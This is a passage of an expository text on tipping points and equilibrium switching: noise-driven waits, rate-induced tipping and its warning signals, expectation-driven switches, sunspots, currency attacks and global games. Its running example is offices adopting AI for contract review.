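In the long run, ten offices would spend about 92 per cent of the time delegating, and 20 offices would spend 99.9 per cent. The prediction becomes more definite as the group grows, but it soon takes longer to come true than any profession lasts. The barrier formula also gives longer waits for larger groups. When shocks are independent, the variance of their average is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of actors. This variance replaces σ² in the exponent, so the wait grows exponentially with *N*.

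*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) follows a model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and confirms that experimentation and short-sighted choice push players towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a large population where anyone may meet anyone, however, this happens so slowly that history largely determines play over any realistic period. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* adds that stochastic stability assumes vanishing noise in a population of fixed size, and that the favoured equilibrium can change when the population is large enough.

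### Neighbours and shared shocks

The enormous waits depend on every office responding to the whole population and on mistakes being independent. Ellison showed that the outcome can differ when players interact with only a few neighbours.

Switching can be much faster if the 50 offices are arranged in a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours. At *z* = −0.4, delegating to AI is worthwhile when at least 40 per cent of neighbours do it, so one of the two is enough. If two adjacent offices delegate by mistake in the same round, each gives the other a reason to continue and its other neighbour a reason to join. The calculated wait for such a pair is about three rounds, compared with 270 million for the whole population. The practice then spreads around the ring in 24 rounds without further mistakes. Adding offices shortens the wait because a pair can arise in more places. At *z* = −0.6,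 one delegating neighbour is not enough, so the pair stops delegating and the practice does not spread.

Most real networks lie between these extremes. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (Helfmann, Heitzig and colleagues, 2021) simulated people who usually follow the majority of their contacts but sometimes change spontaneously. A group of fifty people who all influenced one another switched back and forth between mostly active and mostly inactive, but only with a high rate of spontaneous change, 30 per cent per step. When the population consisted of tightly knit blocks with a few links between them, one block could tip by itself and make its neighbours more likely to follow, so the initial barrier was that of one block, however large the population.

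Shared shocks remove the protection of large numbers more directly. If each office's shock has variance *s*² and any two shocks have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is

*s*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*].

The second term vanishes as *N* grows, but the first does not. With 10,000 offices and a correlation of only 0.01, the average fluctuates as much as it would for 99 independent offices. The chance of a very large push can be greater than it would be for those 99 offices, because it depends on how extreme the shared events can be. If an event that leads half of all offices to try AI occurs on average once in 100 rounds, the average wait is 100 rounds, whether there are 50 offices or 5 million.

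Offices that buy from the same few AI suppliers would share many shocks, such as price cuts and outages. People can also move together on purpose. *Coalitional stochastic stability (2008)* argues that the standard theory can give unrealistic results where groups can act jointly. If a professional association persuades its members to change in the same month, the change doesn't depend on many of them happening to make errors at the same time.

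A shared shock can also act through payoffs. In the model of varied offices, at *z* = −0.40, about 2 per cent delegate and the hilltop is at 33 per cent. If a supplier's subsidy raises *z* to −0.25 for six years, the calculated share passes 33 per cent after about five years, so it continues to rise after the subsidy ends. The recovery rate stays at 0.39 a year until the subsidy begins, so measuring it would give no warning of the subsidy.

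## Rate-induced tipping when conditions outrun adjustment

A system can leave a stable state because conditions change too fast for it to adjust, even if that state continues to exist and no shock knocks the system out of it. Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, describe a model of peat soil that has a stable state at every fixed air temperature. The soil adapts if the air warms slowly, but warming above a critical rate sets off a sudden release of carbon. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) calls such tipping a failure to adapt.

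### A valley that moves sideways

The simplest example from Ashwin and colleagues is a fold equation whose landscape can slide:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ.

Here λ is an outside condition that rises at rate r, and μ stays fixed. If λ is held constant, the valley floor lies at x = −λ − √μ and the hilltop at x = −λ + √μ. The recovery rate is 2√μ for every value of λ. A rise in λ therefore moves the valley without making it shallower or narrower.

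To find out whether the system keeps up, measure its position relative to the moving landscape, y = x + λ. Since λ grows at rate r,

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r).

This is a fold equation again, with μ − r in place of μ. When r is below μ, y has a stable value at −√(μ − r), and the system trails the valley floor by a constant √μ − √(μ − r). When r reaches the critical rate, μ, the stable value merges with the unstable value, +√(μ − r), and both disappear. At any faster drift, the system escapes from every starting point, including the valley floor.

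The further the ball falls behind the valley floor, the faster it rolls back, until it is halfway between the floor and the hilltop. There its speed reaches a maximum of μ, and beyond that point the slope flattens out. If the valley moves faster than μ, the ball cannot keep up.

Ashwin and colleagues give a simpler rule for slow drift, in which the lag is the speed of the stable state divided by the recovery rate. The rule fails near the critical rate because it assumes the pull keeps growing all the way to the unstable state. If it did, the critical rate would be 4μ, four times the true value.

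Rate-induced tipping depends on how fast the stable state moves rather than how fast the outside condition changes. If a small change in the condition moves the stable state a long way, even a slow change can be too fast for the system to follow. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) notes that this kind of tipping can occur even when the outside input changes much more slowly than the system recovers.

### Recovery relative to a moving state

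The recovery rate with λ frozen gives no warning of tipping at any r. But when the system is already lagging behind its moving stable equilibrium, a disturbance decays at the rate 2√(μ − r), which falls to zero at the critical rate. These values are for μ = 1.

| Rate of drift r | Recovery rate with λ frozen | Recovery rate relative to the moving state | Lag behind the valley floor |
|---|---|---|---|
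| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.96 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Rate-induced tipping can show critical slowing down when the rate of drift increases gradually, so the common statement that it has none is too strong. In *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, Ritchie and Sieber (2017) point out that such an increase is a slow passage through a fold, once positions are measured relative to the moving landscape. If r climbed from 0 to 1 over 1,000 time units, an analyst would have hundreds of units in which to notice that recovery was slowing.

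Suppose instead that λ has been constant and suddenly starts to rise at a rate of 2. Calculated from the equation, the system passes the hilltop after 1.6 time units, and after that stopping λ would not bring it back. Before the surge, a disturbance took 0.35 units to halve, so there is time to observe only a few recoveries. At a rate of 1.04, just above the critical rate, the system takes about 14 units to reach the hilltop.

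Measuring recovery during the drift also requires separating fluctuations from the movement of the stable state. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, shows how much this can weaken the warning signal, using an ordinary fold that the outside condition crosses quickly. Across 10,000 simulated runs, variance and autocorrelation rose steeply just before the system tipped, but only long after the condition had passed the fold. Real observers have one run and must estimate these indicators from a short stretch of it. When Lohmann did this, the estimated rise was far smaller, even after subtracting the exact trend. Subtracting an estimated straight line from each stretch made it smaller still, because the line absorbed some of the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

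### Shifts that come to an end

Most changes stop eventually, so their size matters as well as their speed. In *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) test whether a state is vulnerable by comparing the landscape before and after the shift. If the new hilltop lies beyond the old valley floor, a fast enough shift leaves the ball on the wrong side of the hilltop, whereas a slow one carries it along with the valley. In the equation with μ = 1, λ must rise by more than 2 for tipping to occur, so a rise of 1.5 is harmless at any speed.

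A brief shift can also exceed the critical rate for steady, unending drift without causing tipping. In Ritchie and Sieber's main example, μ = 1 and λ rises from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve, fastest at time 0. The system tips if their speed parameter exceeds 4/3. At that value the peak rate of drift is 3, three times the steady critical rate. They show that for longer and gentler shifts, the critical peak rate falls towards the steady one.

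Whether a system is in danger can therefore depend on the future forcing. Suppose a system has fallen behind to y = 0.5, still short of the hilltop at 1. Ashwin and colleagues' formula for the critical rate from a given starting point is μ − y² in this region, which gives 0.75. The system recovers if the rise in λ now slows to 0.7 and escapes if the rise continues at 0.8. No statistic computed from the past record can distinguish these two cases. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest measuring the distance to the moving threshold instead, but this requires a reliable model and knowledge of the future forcing.

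### Indicators that rise late

Ritchie and Sieber (2016) set the speed parameter at 1.25, slightly below the critical value of 4/3, and added weak noise. About 36 per cent of runs tipped, though none would have without the noise. They calculated variance and autocorrelation from the probability distribution of all possible runs.

When the valley was moving fastest, autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and variance rose noticeably only afterwards. Both indicators still rose before the typical escape, because escapes were also delayed and were most frequent at about time 1.5. The warning would seem too late to anyone who treated the moment of fastest change as the tipping point.

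The delay follows from the lag. In a calculation without noise, the state is about halfway between the valley floor and the hilltop at time 0. It keeps falling behind until about time 0.9, when it is 90 per cent of the way to the hilltop, even though the drift has slowed to an eighth of its peak. On the upper half of the slope, the pull back to the valley floor weakens towards the hilltop, so disturbances grow. The fluctuations therefore spread after the fastest change, and the noise is then most likely to carry the system over.

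This warning is of limited use. By time 1.5 the condition has completed more than 99 per cent of its shift, so if the only remedy is to slow the change, most of the chance to do so has passed by the time the indicators have clearly risen.

Well below the critical rate, drift also makes escape by noise more likely, because it lowers the barrier the noise must overcome. With σ = 0.6, a steady drift of 0.34 raises the risk about 25-fold, as much as lowering μ from 1 to 0.66 did in the ordinary fold equation. Ritchie and Sieber (2017) show that an analyst can miss this effect completely by assuming that the fluctuations are always in balance around the current valley floor. That assumption gives a nearly constant risk of escape throughout the shift, because the valley's shape never changes.

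### Measuring whether the system keeps up

If lag is the cause, it makes sense to look for it directly. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tracking error, the distance between the system's state and its current stable state. At each step, recovery reduces this error and the movement of the stable state adds to it.

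Observers seldom know where the stable state is, so Nathaniel and colleagues use an indirect measure. They describe the system with many functions of its state, such as past values or features learned by a neural network, and fit a linear rule that predicts the next values of these functions. The Koopman residual is the size of the prediction error. For rate-induced tipping, they also include the outside condition in the description. They prove that the part of the stable state's movement that the fitted rule cannot represent sets a lower limit on the residual, apart from a correction for noise and curvature.

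They compared runs that tipped with runs that did not. The rate-induced tests used three models: Ashwin and colleagues' sliding fold, an oscillator whose centre moves, and a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation. In the first two, the condition changed half as fast in the runs that did not tip. In the ocean model, the rate parameter was 0.017 in the runs that tipped and 0.005 in those that did not.

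The standard indicators, variance and autocorrelation, predicted tipping poorly. In the oscillator, both rose whether or not the system tipped. In the ocean model, variance also rose in runs that did not tip, so it would have given false alarms. The residual that included the outside condition rose much more in the runs that tipped.

Nathaniel and colleagues scored each indicator by the probability that it ranks a random tipping run above a random non-tipping one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their residual scored higher than the standard indicators in all three rate-induced tests. Its advantage was less consistent for ordinary folds and similar bifurcations, where there is a sound basis for using variance and autocorrelation as indicators.

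The rate-induced scores call for caution. The tipping runs of the sliding fold used the speed of 1.25, at which the system tips only with the help of noise, so that test mixed rate-induced and noise-induced tipping. The two groups of runs also differed in how fast the condition changed, and the new residual used the condition as an input while variance and autocorrelation did not. Some of the residual's advantage could therefore reflect the faster forcing, which an observer could measure without any theory of tipping.

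A test on a full climate model avoids part of this problem. Ten simulations followed the same emissions scenario, and the Atlantic circulation weakened markedly in two of them. The residual rose earlier and more strongly in those two when sea-ice flow through the Denmark Strait was the outside condition, especially around 2150. But two cases are very few, and they stood out less clearly with some other choices of condition.

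The residual also has no natural danger level. Nathaniel and colleagues give an example in which a system lags behind its moving stable state while the residual stays at exactly zero, because the fitted rule describes the lag perfectly. They acknowledge that a rise in the residual is hard to interpret without non-tipping runs for comparison. This is a problem for studying a society or an ocean, which provides only one run.

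*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) reports that neural networks trained on simulated tipping predict rate-induced tipping better than indicators based on critical slowing down. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that these networks are still prone to false alarms in cases unlike their training data.

### Lag and anticipation

*Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023) observes that bureaucracies and political systems generally change more slowly than online social networks, so a change in conditions that the networks can follow may be too fast for the institutions.

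Fast change does not always produce rate-induced tipping, however. In the model of varied, backward-looking offices, the low equilibrium and the hilltop move towards each other as *z* rises, so the hilltop never passes where the low equilibrium started. Offices that adjust slowly trail below the equilibrium, so they switch at a higher *z* when *z* rises faster.

Lag is more dangerous when an office has to keep something matched to changing conditions. Suppose its AI system reviews more contracts each month, so it needs more staff who can check the results. A small shortage of checkers prompts more training. But in a severe shortage, experienced checkers have no time to train anyone, so training slows when the office needs it most. This has the same structure as the sliding fold, which implies a critical rate of growth above which the shortage keeps getting worse. Oversight of AI faces the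 same problem on a larger scale, because it has to keep pace with AI capability.

Unlike an ice sheet, which can respond only to the temperatures it has experienced, an office can train people for next year's contracts. Investors can also act on what they expect. *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) sets out a rule from Gârleanu and Pedersen that investors who pay to trade should move part of the way towards a weighted combination of the portfolios they expect to be best in future.

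An actor who closes the gap to a target at rate *k* trails it by *r*/*k* if the target is today's best position and that position moves steadily at speed *r*. The lag disappears if the target is instead an average of expected future best positions, with weights that decline at the same rate *k*, because this average lies exactly *r*/*k* ahead of today's best position. Following this average is the best rule when the cost of lagging grows with the square of the lag, the cost of moving grows with the square of the speed, and the actor does not discount the future.

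Foresight can also justify moving less. Under the version of the rule in *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals* (2026), investors aim for a smaller position if they expect the signal behind it to fade. When the signal fades as fast as they can adjust, they aim for half the position the signal would otherwise justify.

Anticipation changes the critical rate too. Suppose that actors in the sliding fold expect a drift of *r*ₑ and offset it in advance. The equation becomes dy/dt = y² − (μ − r + *r*ₑ), so only the unanticipated part of the drift can cause tipping. With μ = 1, a drift of 1.5 causes tipping if nobody anticipates it. If the actors anticipate 1.0 of it, the effective drift is 0.5 and they recover from disturbances at a rate of 1.41. An unexpected drift can therefore cause tipping even when a faster drift that actors have prepared for does not.

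The same foresight also makes an actor move before conditions change. If an actor with *k* = 1 a year knows that the best position will jump on a certain date, then under the rule above it will have made 18 per cent of the move a year before that date and half by the date itself. An observer who compared its behaviour only with present conditions would see no cause for the early movement.

Suppose *z* rises by 0.05 a year and every office knows it. With *δ* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.05, an office that weighs its gains over the whole commitment acts as if *z* were already 0.09 higher, which is 1.8 years of progress. In the model of varied offices, the low equilibrium then disappears when *z* reaches about −0.41 instead of −0.32. Recovery still slows before the equilibrium disappears, but both happen 1.8 years earlier than one would expect from present costs. These offices anticipate the technology's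 progress but assume that the share of others who delegate will stay the same, which forward-looking offices have no reason to expect.

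## How a change of expectations alone can switch an equilibrium

An office that looks ahead has to forecast what other offices will do, and those offices have to forecast one another. *History versus Expectations* (Krugman, 1991) uses a model of two industries to show when more than one such forecast can be correct. In the model, a change of expectations can make the economy change direction on a day when wages, technology and the number of workers in each industry all stay the same.

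### What a move is worth

As before, the first industry pays a fixed wage of 1. If x is the second industry's share of the workforce, the second industry pays

1 + β(x − x*),

where β is the strength of complementarity, the counterpart of *b* for the offices, and x* is the share at which the two wages are equal.

Krugman assumes that the total cost of moving rises with the square of the speed, so moving twice as many workers in a year costs four times as much. Workers keep moving until the cost of one more move equals its value, which gives the first equation:

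dx/dt = γq.

Here q is the value of working in the second industry instead of the first, and γ is the speed of adjustment, which is high when moving is cheap. If q is negative, workers move from the second industry to the first.

The value q is the sum of all future wage differences, with later ones discounted at the interest rate r. Krugman treats it like the price of an asset. The return on the asset is today's wage difference plus any rise in q, and this return has to equal the interest rate, so

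dq/dt = rq − β(x − x*).

q depends on future wages as well as today's. If the second industry always pays 0.05 less than the first, q is −0.5 at an interest rate of 10 per cent. But q can be positive with the same wage gap today if many workers are about to join the second industry.

News therefore affects the two variables differently. The share x can change only as fast as people move, because moving any number of workers in an instant would be infinitely expensive. But q is a valuation that depends only on what workers expect from now on. If they all revise their forecasts, q jumps immediately, and x starts moving in a new direction from its current value.

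### When expectations can lead to either outcome

The two equations together produce paths whose shape depends on the roots

[r ± √(r² − 4βγ)]/2.

If r² is greater than 4βγ, both roots are real and the economy moves steadily away from x*, as it does when workers look only at today's wages. The side of x* on which the economy starts therefore determines which equilibrium it reaches.

If r² is less than 4βγ, the roots are complex and the paths spiral outwards. The path that ends with everyone in the second industry now starts from a share below x*, and the path that ends with nobody there starts from a share above x*. The range between these two starting points is the overlap, where self-fulfilling expectations can lead to either outcome.

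The overlap disappears when the interest rate is high, because workers then care little about where others will go later. It also disappears when complementarity is weak, because other people's moves hardly affect wages, or when adjustment is slow, because wages will stay near their present level for years whatever anyone believes.

Krugman's numerical example uses β = 1, r = 0.1 and x* = 0.5, and has no overlap when γ is 0.0025 or below. The other values in this table are calculated from his equations, with time in years.

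| γ | Most workers who ever move in a year | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1.25% of the workforce | None |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 47% to 53% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 35% to 65% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 16% to 84% |
| 0.03 | 15% | 1% to 99% |

Suppose γ is 0.01 and the second industry starts with 45 per cent of workers, so that it pays 0.95. If workers expect it to decline, q is −3.2, about 3.2 per cent of the workforce leaves in the first year, and the industry is empty after ten years. If they expect it to grow, q is 2.2, about 2.2 per cent of the workforce joins in the first year, and everyone works there after 14 years. Either expectation comes true if workers hold it. At a starting share of 30 per cent, only decline is possible, because the poor wages at the start outweigh the good wages later.

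Matsuyama (1991), in *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, found much the same in a model of a country that has not yet industrialised. History alone could not in general determine where the economy ended up, and self-fulfilling expectations often made it possible to escape the pre-industrial state. Krugman credits Matsuyama with first noticing the spirals.

Both results may exaggerate the power of expectations because they treat workers as identical. In *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy*, Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann use a version of Matsuyama's model to argue that differences in individual productivity can stabilise the economy and remove the extra equilibria. Differences between offices had a similar effect in the backward-looking model, where a wide enough spread of tastes left only one equilibrium.

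### The overlap for the offices

The identical offices have an overlap too, and it is easier to calculate. Suppose that every office will delegate at its next review. An office that decides now should then weigh its gains as if the share were constant at 1 − (1 − *x*)*k*, where

*k* = (*θ* + *δ*)/(*θ* + 2*δ*).

If every office is instead expected to keep the task in-house at its next review, the equivalent constant share is *kx*. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling if delegating makes money under the first and loses money under the second.

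With *z* = −0.4, *b* = 1, *θ* = 0.05 and a review every two years on average, the overlap runs from 0 to 76 per cent. If offices were backward-looking, delegation would spread only once 40 per cent of them had delegated. With forward-looking offices, it can spread even if none has delegated yet, because the first to delegate expect others to follow before their commitment ends. If offices reviewed the decision only every 20 years, the overlap would shrink to run from 10 to 60 per cent.

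For the offices, the overlap narrows as reviews become rarer but never disappears. In Krugman's model it does disappear, because workers move slowly when the gain from moving is small, whereas the offices switch at their full rate as soon as there is any gain. Whether slow adjustment rules out self-fulfilling switches therefore depends partly on what makes adjustment slow.

### Nothing moves until everyone does

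Krugman describes two other possibilities inside the overlap. Workers can move into an industry and then leave again, each time because they expect the others to do so. There can also be a random equilibrium, in which the economy stays still for an unpredictable time and then suddenly starts to move.

Suppose that the share is 45 per cent and q is zero, so nobody has a reason to move in either direction. The second industry pays 5 per cent less, which would normally drive workers out. They stay if they believe there is a constant chance that everyone will start moving in, which would raise q at once to 2.2. The chance has to be just large enough to make up for the lower wage:

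0.05 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 2.3% a year.

On these calculated figures, the average wait before q jumps is 44 years. Wages and the share of workers do not change during that time, and the day q jumps is otherwise no different from any other. At a share of 40 per cent, the wage gap is wider and the jump in q is smaller, so the required chance rises to about 7 per cent a year.

Krugman thought most stories in which a change of expectations alone switches the equilibrium were fairly silly, though he found nothing in the model to rule them out. They require everyone to hold the same belief about an event with no visible cause, and then to react at the same moment. A public signal would make this coordination much easier.

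### Sunspots

In economics, a sunspot is a signal that affects no one's payoff and matters only because people coordinate on it. *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007) recounts that the name makes fun of the nineteenth-century economist Jevons, who tried to explain business cycles by actual sunspots. For the offices, a sunspot might be a trade magazine article declaring next year the year of AI contract review. The article doesn't make any AI system cheaper or more accurate, but if each office thinks the others will take it as their cue to delegate, delegating becomes the right choice at *z* = −0.4.

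Cass and Shell (1983) proved in *Do Sunspots Matter?* that sunspots cannot affect what anyone consumes if people share the same beliefs about them and everyone can trade in a complete set of markets, including markets for insurance against sunspots. Suppose someone's consumption did depend on sunspots in equilibrium. Each person could instead have the average of what they would get with and without sunspots. This is feasible because the total supply of goods is the same either way, and people who dislike risk would prefer it. But an equilibrium with complete markets leaves no such improvement available, so consumption cannot depend on sunspots.

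The result fails when some people cannot insure against sunspots. In Cass and Shell's model, one of the two generations cannot because it is born after the sunspots have appeared. If nobody can buy insurance, sunspots can matter exactly when the economy has at least two equilibria without them, and the signal then works like a coin toss between those equilibria. The offices are close to this case because they cannot insure against the rest of the profession changing its mind. Shell stresses that sunspot equilibria are usually not just coin tosses between ordinary equilibria. He and Cass give an example in which sunspots can matter even though there is only one ordinary equilibrium.

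Bank runs show why the probability of the signal is important. If savers knew that a run was certain, they would never deposit their money, so no run could happen. In Shell's work with the economist James Peck, the best contract for savers tolerates a small risk that a sunspot will set off a run, but rules out runs if that risk is large.

Economists have also reproduced the statistics of business cycles in models where sunspots are the only source of uncertainty. This shows that sunspot-driven fluctuations could be large enough to matter, but other models can match the same statistics with real shocks. The difference between a sunspot and minor real news may not be important in practice. Shell cites a result that sunspot equilibria can be the limit of ordinary equilibria as the real effect of the news shrinks to zero.

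### A threshold that everyone sees coming

People sometimes foresee a threshold and act before it arrives, so a sudden move that depends on expectations does not prove that more than one outcome was possible.

The standard example is a government that promises to exchange its currency for foreign money at a fixed rate (a currency peg) while printing money to cover its deficit. Flood and Garber analysed this case in a linear model in 1984, and *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994* (Flood and Kramer, 1996) explains it step by step. While the peg lasts, prices are stable and the public wants to hold a constant amount of domestic money, so it exchanges any newly printed money for foreign currency. If the government prints *m* a month, the central bank's reserves therefore fall by *m* a month, and initial reserves of *R*₀ would run out after *R*₀/*m* months.

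The peg ends sooner than that. Once it has gone, the currency loses value steadily, and people want to hold less of it. The fall in the amount they want to hold is *a* × *m*, where *a* measures how strongly money demand responds to expected depreciation. They get rid of the unwanted money by exchanging it for the last of the reserves while the fixed rate is still available. The attack therefore comes when reserves have fallen to *am*, at the date

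*R*₀/*m* − *a*.

With *R*₀ = 100, *m* = 10 and *a* = 3, the peg falls in month 7 with 30 units of reserves left, not in month 10.

Competition between speculators rules out any other date. The next table uses the same model and also assumes that the public holds 200 units of domestic money during the peg. The last column gives the price of foreign currency just after an attack in that month.

| Month | Reserves before an attack | Price after an attack (peg = 1) |
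|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.15 |

Speculators who bought the reserves in month 5 would pay 1 for something then worth 0.90. If they all planned to attack in month 9, each would expect an instant gain of 10 per cent, but anyone who bought slightly earlier would take that gain from the others. Each therefore has a reason to buy before the rest, which makes the attack earlier and earlier until it falls in month 7, when there is no instant gain.

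Reserves drop from 30 to zero on that day, but the exchange rate does not jump, because a jump on a known date would offer a sure profit. In Krugman's model of workers, the valuation jumps while the quantity changes slowly. The valuation can jump because the change of belief is news, and nobody can profit in advance from a jump that nobody foresees. Reserves can fall all at once because exchanging money, unlike changing industries, costs almost nothing.

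Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, points out that the attack comes early only because people want less money when it is losing value. If their demand for money did not respond in this way (*a* = 0), reserves would last until month 10. If the government prints randomly varying amounts of money, the date of the attack is uncertain. Interest rates then rise as reserves run down, because a collapse is becoming more likely, and the currency falls abruptly when the collapse comes.

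### Which kind of crisis was it?

Real attacks fit this model less well because governments can resist them. In May 1994 the Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion in a week, a quarter of its liquid reserves, to defend the drachma. It then raised overnight penalty rates to 185 per cent, which made it very expensive to borrow drachmas and sell them. Flood and Kramer report that the attack failed.

Another weakness of the standard model is its assumption that central banks don't replace the money that an attack removes from circulation. In *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* (1995), Flood and Garber, two of the model's creators, and Kramer note that central banks usually do. The model therefore offers little guidance on events such as the collapse of the Mexican peso in December 1994.

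Obstfeld's more basic objection is that a government with access to world capital markets can borrow reserves, so it abandons a peg when defending it becomes too painful, not when reserves run out. How painful the defence is depends on what investors expect. If they expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest on the government's debt, and the added cost can lead the government to devalue. If they had expected the peg to last, interest rates would have been lower and the same government might have kept the peg. This restores two equilibria and the possibility of an avoidable crisis.

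Sweden's experience in 1992 supports this view. In September its central bank raised the overnight lending rate to 500 per cent a year and kept the peg, but in November it abandoned the peg without a comparable defence. By then the country was in recession, unemployment was more than double its average over the previous decade, and the departure of Britain and Italy from Europe's exchange-rate system had made leaving less embarrassing. Obstfeld concludes that Sweden's loss of reserves was a symptom of the crisis, not its cause.

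He also argues that markets hardly saw the crisis coming. A German investor who kept money in one-month krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 would have lost 0.12 per cent a year, compared with a gain of 9.73 per cent in German marks. These figures show that investors were not sure of a devaluation, but not that they thought it impossible. The period ends with the collapse, so it has the same selection problem as climate or fishery records chosen because they contain jumps.

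### When the offices know where the technology is going

Foresight can also leave only one possible outcome. Suppose *z* starts at −0.8 with no office delegating and rises by 0.05 a year, and every office knows it will keep rising past zero. Backward-looking offices would wait until *z* = 0. With *b* = 1, *δ* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.05, forward-looking offices start to delegate when *z* reaches −0.57, about 11 years earlier.

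As with the peg, no later starting date can last. If the offices all planned to start at *z* = −0.3, an office with a review a few months earlier would spend most of its commitment alongside others that delegate, so it would gain by starting at that review. The others could work this out too, and the starting date would move earlier. It stops moving at *z* = −0.57 because an office that started before then would lose more early on than it gained later, even if all the others joined in. The first offices to delegate at that point lose money for about 17 months and then profit as others join them.

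This argument depends on where progress stops. If every office knows that progress will stop at *z* = −0.1, no office ever gains by delegating alone. An office that expects the others never to start delegating is then right not to start either, and the profession can stay as it is or switch, with the same technology and costs.

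## When small shocks fix the moment of the switch

Frankel and Pauzner show that the profession can either stay as it is or switch only if *z* is constant. If *z* keeps changing at random, even very slightly, and could reach values at which one choice is best whatever the others do, then for each combination of *z* and *x* there is only one correct forecast that rational offices can make of what the others will do. Sunspots then have no effect, because there is no other correct forecast for the offices to switch to.

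### From a remote extreme to a single dividing line

In Frankel and Pauzner's model, actors can all see the current *z* and *x*, and they revise their choices at random times, as the offices do. The outside advantage *z* follows a Brownian motion (the continuous version of a random walk), possibly with a trend.

They illustrate the argument with the price of oil. Workers choose between cottage production and manufacturing, which uses more oil but becomes more productive as more people work in it. Suppose that cottage production is the dominant choice once oil costs $1,000 a barrel, and that oil now costs $999. If the price were fixed, everyone could stay in manufacturing forever. But a fluctuating price could easily reach $1,000 before a worker's next chance to move, and other workers would then start to leave. A worker who has a chance to move at $999 therefore leaves manufacturing. Since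 everyone can work this out, the same reasoning applies with $999 in place of $1,000, and workers also leave at $998.

The same reasoning works upwards from very low oil prices. If manufacturing is dominant below $1, workers choose it at $1.01, and therefore at $1.02. Both chains eventually stop, at $50 and $10 in the example, because a worker loses more by following them as the price moves further from the extreme. Between those prices, workers choose whichever industry is large enough at the current price, so history still matters, but expectations can no longer vary freely.

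For the offices, one chain of reasoning starts where delegating is better even if every later reviewer keeps the task in-house. When no office delegates, this boundary is roughly *z* = 0. When *z* is just below the boundary, an office knows that *z* will probably be above it for part of the office's commitment, while other offices are delegating. The office therefore gains by delegating too, which moves the boundary down. Repeating this step produces a limiting line, and offices always delegate when *z* is above it.

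Frankel and Pauzner then have to show that offices always keep the task below the same line. They take a copy of the line, slide it down to values of *z* so low that keeping the task is dominant, and move it back up as far as the opposite chain of reasoning allows. If the copy stopped short of the original, two offices facing the same share *x*, one on each line, would both be indifferent between keeping the task and delegating it. Because the lines have the same shape, the same future changes in *z* would lead both offices to expect the same path of *x*. But the office on the upper line would have a higher *z* throughout and so would gain more from delegating. The two offices could not then both be indifferent, so the lines must coincide.

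The shocks can be arbitrarily small, but they must be able to carry *z* into both dominance regions eventually. They must also persist, so that today's *z* helps predict tomorrow's, and they must come often. If *z* changed only once in a decade, the share of offices that delegate could move so far from the dividing line in the meantime that the next shock would be too weak to reverse it. Occasional large jumps are allowed as long as *z* also fluctuates continuously between them.

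### When the offices switch

The theorem does not give the line's location, but Frankel and Pauzner derive a formula for it when shocks are very small. The values below are calculated from that formula for the shared example and do not appear in their paper.

Consider an office that reviews its decision when *z* and *x* are exactly on the line. A small shock soon pushes them off it, and after that the movement feeds itself. If offices start to delegate, the share rises at the rate *δ*(1 − *x*), and if they retreat, it falls at the rate *δx*. The chances of the two outcomes are in the same proportion, 1 − *x* and *x*. Over the office's commitment, a rise is worth as much as a constant share of 1 − (1 − *x*)*k* and a fall as much as a constant share of *kx*, where *k* = (*θ* + *δ*)/(*θ* + 2*δ*) as before. Weighting these by their chances and setting the expected gain to zero gives the line:

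*z* = −*b*(*δ* + *θx*)/(*θ* + 2*δ*).

If no office delegates, the switch therefore comes when *z* rises past −*bδ*/(*θ* + 2*δ*). If all of them delegate, they go back when *z* falls below −*b*(*θ* + *δ*)/(*θ* + 2*δ*). With *b* = 1 and *θ* = 0.05:

| Offices | Average time between reviews | *z* at which they start to delegate | *z* at which they go back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking, *δ* = 1 | 1 year | −0.49 | −0.51 | 0.02 |
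| Forward-looking, *δ* = 0.5 | 2 years | −0.48 | −0.52 | 0.05 |
| Forward-looking, *δ* = 0.05 | 20 years | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Forward-looking, *δ* = 0.005 | 200 years | −0.08 | −0.92 | 0.83 |
| Backward-looking | Any | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Forward-looking offices that review every two years switch at *z* = −0.48, when an office that delegates alone still loses 0.48. This is the lowest *z* at which a move from zero could be self-fulfilling, so the offices switch as early as expectations allow. The earlier figure of −0.57 is lower because it assumes that *z* is certain to rise by 0.05 a year, whereas the formula that gives −0.48 treats the trend as negligible.

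The position of the line depends only on the ratio of *θ* to *δ*. A review every 200 years is unrealistic for a software contract, but an office that reviews every two years and discounts gains at 50 per cent a year behaves like those in the third row.

Easy revision almost removes the effect of history. In the first row, a profession that has switched completely would switch back if *z* fell by just over 0.02, whereas backward-looking offices would switch back only if it fell by 1. A switch that such a small change can reverse hardly counts as tipping, even if it looks sudden.

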